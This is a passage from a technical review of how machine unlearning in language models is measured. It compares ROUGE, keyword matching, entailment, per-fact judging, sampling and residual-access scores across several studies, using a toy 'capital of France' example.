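Four membership inference scores complete the twelve, with overall scores between 0.61 and 0.71. ROUGE is eighth overall and eleventh for faithfulness.

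Extraction strength does better partly because it gives less credit for frame words. A model that answers "Marseille" fails to produce "Paris" even when given "The capital of France is", so its extraction strength is 0, while its ROUGE score is 0.83. This advantage depends on the fact coming late in the sentence. If the stored answer were "Paris is the capital of France", a model that had forgotten Paris could still finish the sentence after seeing its first word, and would score 5/6. Extraction strength also requires the exact words of the stored answer, so a model that knows the fact but phrases it differently can score low.

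Paraphrasing raised ROUGE's faithfulness from 0.79 to 0.89, but it is not entirely clear whether Dorna and colleagues paraphrased the questions or the reference answers. They write that their tests use paraphrased questions, because TOFU otherwise reuses the questions from training. However, their definition of paraphrased ROUGE mentions only "paraphrases", and the related probability score uses a reworded answer. Unlike rewording the question, rewording the reference changes only the sentence that the model's answer is matched against.

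If they reworded the reference, that could help, as the toy sentence shows. Against the usual reference, the correct reply "Paris is the capital of France" scores lower than the Marseille sentence. Against "France has Paris as its capital", that reply and "The capital of France is Paris" both score 2/6, and the Marseille sentence scores 1/6. A new sentence frame removes the advantage of having memorised the old one, but a paraphrase that happened to keep the old frame would not help.

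Dorna and colleagues then ranked unlearning methods, measuring memorisation with the four metrics at the top of the table and leaving out ROUGE. Paraphrased probability was one of the four, although its faithfulness of 0.71 was the lowest of all twelve metrics. Its relearning score of 0.98 raised its overall score to 0.01 above that of paraphrased ROUGE.

### A replication in 2026

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) repeated the test in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, using the same design, model family and forget set but 150 unlearned models instead of about 400. They wanted to assess their own metric, the unlearning depth score. It copies the unlearned model's internal state at one layer into the original model, which still has the facts, and measures how much less probable the fact words become. If the unlearned model has lost the facts, the drop should be as large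 as when the state comes from a retain-only model. In their own comparison of 20 metrics, the unlearning depth score ranked first, with a faithfulness of 0.97 and an overall score of 0.95. It requires access to the model's internals, and its full form also requires a retain-only model.

The table sets the two studies side by side for some of the metrics they share.

| Metric | Faithfulness, 2025 | Faithfulness, 2026 | Relearning, 2025 | Relearning, 2026 | Overall, 2025 | Overall, 2026 |
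|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Most of the drop in ROUGE's overall score comes from relearning. If the 2026 relearning figure were replaced with the 2025 one, the overall score would be 0.68.

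Lee and colleagues changed the formulas, and that is the obvious suspect. They objected that the originals penalise only a rise in the score. Rounding the weights can make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE whatever it knows, and the original Q gives full marks for that. Their versions count changes in both directions:

Q = 1 − |score after − score before| / (score after + score before)

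R = 1 − |unlearned model's gain − retain-only model's gain| / (|unlearned model's gain| + |retain-only model's gain|)

For a model that recovers faster than the retain-only model, however, the new R is more lenient. If the old value is r, the new value is 2r/(1 + r), which is larger whenever r is between 0 and 1. For example, if the model gains 0.40 and the retain-only model gains 0.10, R is 0.25 under the old formula and 0.40 under the new one. The new formula lowers R only for models that recover more slowly than the retain-only model or whose score drops. Lee and colleagues attribute ROUGE's low score to rapid recovery, so the formula is unlikely to be the main reason for it.

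The remaining possible explanation is a difference in the models. Both groups relearned with one pass through the forget set at the same learning rate, but their unlearned models came from different settings, and the filter then picks a different subset for each metric. R is also very sensitive to how much the retain-only model gains. When the unlearned model gains 0.20, the new R is 0.18 if the retain-only model gains 0.02 and 0.33 if it gains 0.04. A 0.02 difference in the retain-only model's gain could thus account for a large part of the gap between the studies, so the relearning scores are better read as a ranking than as quantities.

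Lee and colleagues give no reason for the lower faithfulness. Truth ratio and the two probability scores were within 0.01 of the 2025 figures, while all three versions of ROUGE were 0.05 to 0.08 lower. This suggests the cause is how the models generated their answers or how the software scored them. For instance, Lee and colleagues let the model write up to 200 tokens, and such settings affect ROUGE but not the probability of a fixed sentence. But exact memorisation, which doesn't require the model to write its own answer, also fell by 0.08. Chance could also produce a gap of this size if the second group trained new pools of models. By a common approximation, an AUROC of 0.79 from 30 models against 30 has a standard error of about 0.06, and more if models that share training data behave alike.

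### A contrary result with images

Both studies use a one-billion-parameter model and TOFU, a dataset about invented authors. As Dorna and colleagues warn, TOFU's full-sentence answers are hard to score with ROUGE, so their 0.79 is weak evidence of how well ROUGE would work on a benchmark whose answers are single names.

In October 2026, Chen, He and colleagues ran the same kind of test in *Open-MMUnlearning* on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. They used MLLMU-Bench, a privacy benchmark whose facts researchers first teach the model by fine-tuning. Among 13 metrics, BLEU had the highest overall score, 0.95, followed by ROUGE-L with 0.92.

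| Metric | Faithfulness | 4-bit weights | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Truth ratio | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on truth ratios | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Probability | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

BLEU ranks fourth and ROUGE-L fifth on faithfulness alone, but their robustness moves them to the top. Robustness ranged from 0.43 for one of the membership inference scores, which got only 0.30 under relearning, to 0.99 for BLEU and nearly 1 for truth ratio. A metric could be robust without being informative. For example, a classification test that barely separated the pools (0.60) scored 0.95 for robustness. ROUGE-L scored 0.96 under relearning, compared with 0.48 for ROUGE in the 2025 study.

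ROUGE-L may have scored high on relearning because the model had not learned the material very firmly. Chen and colleagues compared unlearning methods using one figure for forgetting that combined eight scores, including ROUGE-L and BLEU. It was 0.69 for the model before any unlearning and 0.70 for the retain-only model. With the two this close, an unlearned model may have little hidden knowledge to recover, in which case its answers would improve about as fast under relearning as the retain-only model's. The pools differ enough for ROUGE-L to separate them fairly well, so the model had learned something, but this may be an easier test for overlap scores than the one on TOFU.

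The competing metrics were also weaker, since the 13 do not include extraction strength and exact memorisation, the two best metrics in the 2025 study. The training data may also have favoured overlap scores. For the faithfulness test, GPT-4o produced reworded questions and expanded answers, and a model that learns an expanded answer may well keep the reference's words and add to them, which recall doesn't penalise.

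BLEU has the same weakness as ROUGE-L. It is the geometric mean of the shares of the answer's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, lowered if the answer is shorter than the reference. For "The capital of France is Marseille" the shares are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, and BLEU is 0.76. For "Paris is the capital of France" they are 1, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and BLEU is 0.56. The wrong answer scores higher, by a slightly wider margin than under ROUGE-L. Chen and colleagues add a similar caution to their ranking, that how well overlap scores detect a fact may depend on how closely the model's wording follows the reference.

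## Changes to overlap scoring that have been proposed

Most of the proposed changes keep the stored answer but change what the scorer checks for in the reply. The table applies several of them to replies about France, with "The capital of France is Paris" as the reference. The implication and contradiction columns show how a careful reader would judge each reply, and a real classifier may not reach the same verdict.

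| Reply | ROUGE-L recall | Contains "Paris" | Implies the reference | Share of "France" and "Paris" present | Contradicts the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | 0.67 | yes | yes | 2/2 | no |
| Paris | 0.17 | yes | only with the question | 1/2 | no |
| The capital of France is Marseille. | 0.83 | no | no | 1/2 | yes |
| I do not know what the capital of France is. | 0.83 | no | no | 1/2 | no |
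| I am not certain, but I believe the capital is Paris. | 0.67 | yes | unclear | 1/2 | no |
| The capital of France is not Paris. | 1.00 | yes | no | 2/2 | yes |
| The capital of France is Lyon, Marseille, Nice or Paris. | 1.00 | yes | no | 2/2 | no |

### Looking only for the fact

The simplest change is to ignore the frame words and check whether the fact words occur. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this for TOFU questions that ask for an author's full name, scoring a reply 1 if it contains the exact full name and 0 otherwise. "Basil Al-Kuwaiti" would score 0 if the correct name is "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti".

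On the France replies, a search for "Paris" accepts the reworded sentence and the bare answer, and rejects the Marseille reply and the polite refusal. Unlike overlap scoring, it gives no credit for matching the words around the answer and does not penalise a different word order. But it still accepts the denial and the list of four cities, and it misses other names for the same thing, such as "UNCLOS" for the full name of the treaty. A search that ignores word boundaries also finds "male" inside "female".

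Yoon and colleagues reported that their keyword score had a correlation of 0.992 with a model judge's score and 0.995 with sentence similarity. They did not compare it with ROUGE. The correlations appear to be calculated from averages rather than single replies. The paper lists eight averages for each score, from four stages of further training on each of two datasets, and recalculating from these gives nearly the same correlations. For one dataset, all four keyword averages and all four judge averages are 0, so the correlation between those two scores mostly shows that both separate the two datasets.

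The keyword and judge scores differ more in level than their correlations suggest. All the averages are multiples of 0.1, which fits a test of ten names. For the dataset that brought names back, the keyword averages are 0.2, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and the judge's are 0.3, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9. On that basis, the model recovered 24 of 40 names by keyword match and 31 by the judge's scoring. The exact match probably missed some names that the model wrote slightly differently, though the judge may also have been too generous.

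Yoon and colleagues also tested for a leak that keyword scoring also misses. They gave the unlearned model the question and the opening of the stored answer, up to the word before the name. In the toy example, this would mean asking for the capital of France and starting the reply with "The capital of France is". The model then gave the correct name about 90% of the time, at stages of unlearning where it rarely did so without the opening. Unlearning lowered the probability of the frame words more than that of the names, which is direct evidence that overlap can fall because the frame is damaged while the fact survives. When they unlearned with varied phrasings of the questions instead, the rate with the supplied opening was 30% after 25 steps and zero later.

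Keyword scoring also requires someone to choose the keywords. Cong and colleagues had two people mark the sensitive passages in the 400 TOFU answers of their forget set, counting only information that was not already in the question. The two marked 1,739 passages, more than four per answer. The same rule is good for choosing keywords in general, since a model can repeat words from the question without knowing the answer.

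Singh and colleagues avoided this work by building LPF from questions whose stored answers are a single name, date or short phrase. If the reference is just "Paris", ROUGE-L recall only checks whether the reply contains that word, which gives the results in the third column of the table. When the reference is a longer name, a reply can still earn partial credit, so "Bridget Jones" scores 0.50 against "Bridget Bishop". F1 doesn't work well with such short references because every extra word around the name lowers a correct reply's score.

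Short references remove nearly all of the false retention but leave much of the false forgetting. On RWKU's fill-in-the-blank questions, which are close to this format, NPO's ROUGE score was still well below the judge's score. Some knowledge also can't be expressed in a short answer. For instance, TOFU includes questions about how authors' backgrounds shaped their books, which a test limited to names and dates would leave out.

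### Comparing meanings

*R-TOFU* combines ROUGE-L recall with two measures of meaning. One is a similarity score from Sentence-BERT, a model trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The score compares the model's replies before and after unlearning, instead of comparing the later reply with the stored answer. This helps if the original model already worded the fact in its own way, but if the original reply was wrong, a high similarity shows only that the model still makes the same mistake.

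A shared topic also raises the similarity score, so the score would barely distinguish the Marseille answer from the correct one. *R-TOFU* gives a related example in which two reasoning traces had high similarity because their first sentences were identical, although their later steps differed.

The entailment score is the share of replies that imply the stored answer, as judged by a classifier. On the France replies, a good classifier would accept the reworded sentence and reject Marseille, the refusal, the denial and the list of cities, which is better than ROUGE-L or a keyword search can do. The classifier has trouble with "Paris" alone, since a single word implies nothing without the question. A reply must also imply the whole stored answer, so if that answer names both parents' professions, a reply that gives only the father's counts as no leak.

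*R-TOFU* combines the three measures for final answers as follows, where R is ROUGE-L recall, S the similarity and E the share of replies that imply the stored answer:

answer forget efficacy = 3 / (1/(1 − R) + 1/(1 − S) + 1/(1 − E))

If a model answers every question correctly in new words, E is 1 and this harmonic mean is 0, however low the overlap is. The entailment term can therefore correct false forgetting, but not false retention. A model that always replies in the style of "The capital of France is Marseille", with R at 0.83, E at 0 and S at, say, 0.90, scores 0.18 even though its answers are all wrong. The floor also limits the score. The *R-TOFU* model had a forget-set ROUGE of 0.40 before it had learned anything about the invented authors, and a model at that level cannot score above 0.82, even with S and E both at 0.

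*ReLearn* (2025), which trains a model on substitute answers in order to overwrite the old ones, uses entailment together with a check for entities such as names and places. Let E_i be the share of the reference's critical entities that appear in reply i, and let c₁ and c₂ be two cut-offs. With N questions, and with I equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise,

Knowledge Forget Rate = (1/N) × Σ I(E_i < c₁, or reply i contradicts the reference)

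Knowledge Retain Rate = (1/N) × Σ I(E_i > c₂, and reply i does not contradict the reference)

The contradiction check correctly handles the Marseille answer and the denial, which overlap handles badly. The entity check works less well if it also counts entities from the question. In the table, the bare "Paris", the polite refusal and the hedged answer each contain one of the two entities and contradict nothing, so no choice of cut-offs can separate the refusal from the two answers that give the fact. Leaving out "France", as Cong and colleagues' rule for marking passages would, solves this.

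Cong and colleagues used both rates, and their results can be compared with human ratings. Three volunteers rated 100 TOFU samples from 1 to 3 for forgetting and retention without knowing which method had produced them. The table lists the methods by the volunteers' forgetting scores. DPO is direct preference optimisation, and the fourth row is Cong and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Readers, forget set | Forget rate | ROUGE-L, forget set | Readers, retain set | Retain rate | ROUGE-L, retain set |
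|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.98 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 2.86 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| ReLearn | 2.67 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 2.07 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Decouple to Forget | 2.56 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 2.76 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| DPO | 2.10 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 2.20 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

On the forget set, the Knowledge Forget Rate ranks the five methods in the same order as the readers do, while ROUGE-L ranks DPO third and the readers rank it last. On the retain set, ROUGE-L matches the readers' order exactly, and the Knowledge Retain Rate swaps ReLearn and DPO. Five methods are too few to choose a metric by, but the result fits the view that overlap is less misleading on the retain set, where training has reinforced the stored wording.

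The forget rate doesn't detect nonsense. Gradient ascent gets a perfect 1.00, even though GPT-4o rated the fluency of its replies 1.03 out of 5. The forget rate may also understate forgetting in models that refuse to answer. RULE, a method that trains models to refuse, had a ROUGE-L of only 0.18 on the forget set but a forget rate of 0.62. Its replies may have leaked facts in new words, or some of its refusals may have named enough entities to count as remembered. Reading a sample of the replies would show which happened.

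### Scoring one fact at a time

When a reference answer contains several facts, a single score has to cover all of them. Skow and colleagues split each reference answer into its smallest separate facts and had a model judge whether the reply disclosed each one fully, partly or not at all. They counted a reply as a full leak if it fully disclosed every fact, and as "any disclosure" if it at least partly disclosed one.

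Splitting the toy sentence changes nothing because it contains only one fact. It helps in the example with both parents' professions, where "Her father was a florist" discloses one of the two facts. ROUGE-L gave that reply 0.25, and a test for the whole answer would give it 0. With splitting, the order of facts in a reply no longer matters, and additional text doesn't lower the score.

The two rates depend heavily on how many facts an answer has. If a reference contains k facts and a model discloses each with probability q, independently of the others, then

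full leak rate = q^k

any-disclosure rate = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If a model discloses each fact independently with probability q = 0.5, it discloses all the facts in 6% of four-fact answers and at least one fact in 94%. For one-fact answers, both rates are 50%. Facts in the same answer probably surface together more often than independence implies, so the real gap between the two rates is likely to be smaller. A paper can avoid this dependence on the number of facts by also reporting the share of all facts disclosed, which is 50% in both cases.

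The method relies on the judge to recognise partial facts, and this was its weak point when Skow and colleagues compared the judge with a human reader on 192 facts. The two agreed on 94.7% of the verdicts about full leaks, but the judge's rate for any disclosure was 11.4 points lower than the reader's. Two model judges had disagreed on half of the sampled answers, so the test was harder than average.

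### Scoring many answers

All these changes can still miss a fact that the model gives only some of the time. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024), Scholten and colleagues argue that one greedy answer shows too little of the range of answers a model can give. They propose sampling many answers and putting statistical bounds on the result. They report that tests on greedy answers can wrongly suggest that unlearning has worked.

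Suppose a model replies "The capital of France is Marseille" 70% of the time and "Paris is the capital of France" 30% of the time. The greedy answer is wrong every time, so a keyword search on it finds no leak. Ten samples would include the correct sentence with a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If a researcher draws n independent samples and none contains the fact, the probability of a leak per answer is, with 95% confidence, below

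1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 26% for ten samples and 3% for a hundred.

Sampling more answers does not correct the scorer's errors. In this example, a model that leaks the fact in 30% of its answers has a mean ROUGE-L recall of 0.78 over many samples, lower than the 0.83 of a model that always says Marseille. Sampling needs a scorer that can recognise the fact in each answer. If that scorer is a model judge, its errors on single answers add up, as they do in worst-case scoring.

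Changing how the model answers can also expose leaks. *R-TOFU* compares normal reasoning with two settings that suppress it. One forces an empty reasoning section, and the other inserts a short remark saying that the model can answer without much thought. After four passes of training to give a direct refusal, one model appeared to have forgotten completely when judged by its forget-set ROUGE under normal reasoning, but its score remained high in the other two settings. The scorer was the same in all three settings, so the difference came from the answers.

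### Measuring from the retain-only model

A score can allow for the retain-only floor by placing the unlearned model between the retain-only model and the model before unlearning. Skow and colleagues define what they call residual access as

R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

where p_U, p_O and p_FT are the scores of the unlearned model, the retain-only model and the model before unlearning. A value of 0 matches the retain-only model, and 1 means that unlearning changed nothing. They apply it to the probability of the stored answer, but the same formula works with ROUGE-L, and it gave the 40% for gradient difference in the experiment with two TOFU authors.

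The formula gives a negative value when a model over-forgets. When questions and answers were in languages other than the one used for unlearning, gradient difference removed an average of 110.5% of the gap, pushing the stored answers below the retain-only level.

Errors on single answers remain. Suppose the retain-only model says "The capital of France is Marseille" and the original model recites the reference. The unlearned model says "Paris". Its ROUGE-L recall of 1/6 gives

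R = (1/6 − 5/6) / (1 − 5/6) = −4

By this measure the model has forgotten four times more than it should have, and it has just named the capital.

A small gap between p_FT and p_O also makes the ratio unstable. If p_U is off by 0.02, the result changes by 0.04 when the gap is 0.53 and by 0.40 when it is 0.05. Skow and colleagues therefore leave out cases in which the gap is below 0.05 or the original model's score is below 0.10. To compare methods fairly, they also use the formula to stop each one at the first saved model that has closed at least 95% of the gap on the languages used for unlearning. They then compare what remains in the other languages. Without such a rule, a method can look better at retaining knowledge only because it has not yet forgotten much.

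### The case for keeping plain ROUGE

Plain ROUGE takes very little compute, whereas worst-case scoring with a judge takes thousands of calls for each model. ROUGE also always gives the same score for the same replies and software version. A company can change or withdraw the model behind a judge, after which nobody can reproduce the old scores exactly. Earlier papers report ROUGE, so dropping it makes new methods harder to compare with old ones.

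Keyword search shares most of these advantages, since it also takes little compute, is repeatable and doesn't depend on a judge. Only the scoring is repeatable, though. Cong and colleagues generate answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model's word choice partly random, and average three runs. Scores are also less comparable with earlier papers than they appear, because packages, stemming, length limits and the choice between recall and F1 all change the score. It is uncertain how much changing the judge matters, though using a newer Gemini model barely changed Singh and colleagues' results.

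ROUGE is still useful because it needs no list of keywords and suits requests to remove the wording itself. For facts, it is more useful alongside a keyword score or a judge's verdict than alone. If overlap is low but the keyword still appears, the model has probably reworded the fact, whereas high overlap without the keyword probably means that the model has kept the surrounding wording and lost the fact. Cong and colleagues' method is designed to produce the second pattern.

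### What to report with an overlap score

- **Variant:** recall or F1, the plain or the summary-level version of ROUGE-L, and whether stemming was on.
- **Software:** the name and version of the package.
- **Length limit:** the maximum number of tokens, the share of replies that reached it, the mean length before and after unlearning, and the sampling temperature.
- **Floor:** the score of a retain-only model, or of the original model on invented people if no retain-only model exists, together with the score before unlearning. Cong and colleagues' main table gives the score before unlearning but has no row for a retain-only model.
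- **Refusal rate:** the share of all forget questions that the model declined, with the method used to detect refusals.
- **Sample answers:** a few dozen replies drawn at random, with their scores. Publishing every reply is better still, because other researchers can then rescore them with a method that does not exist yet.
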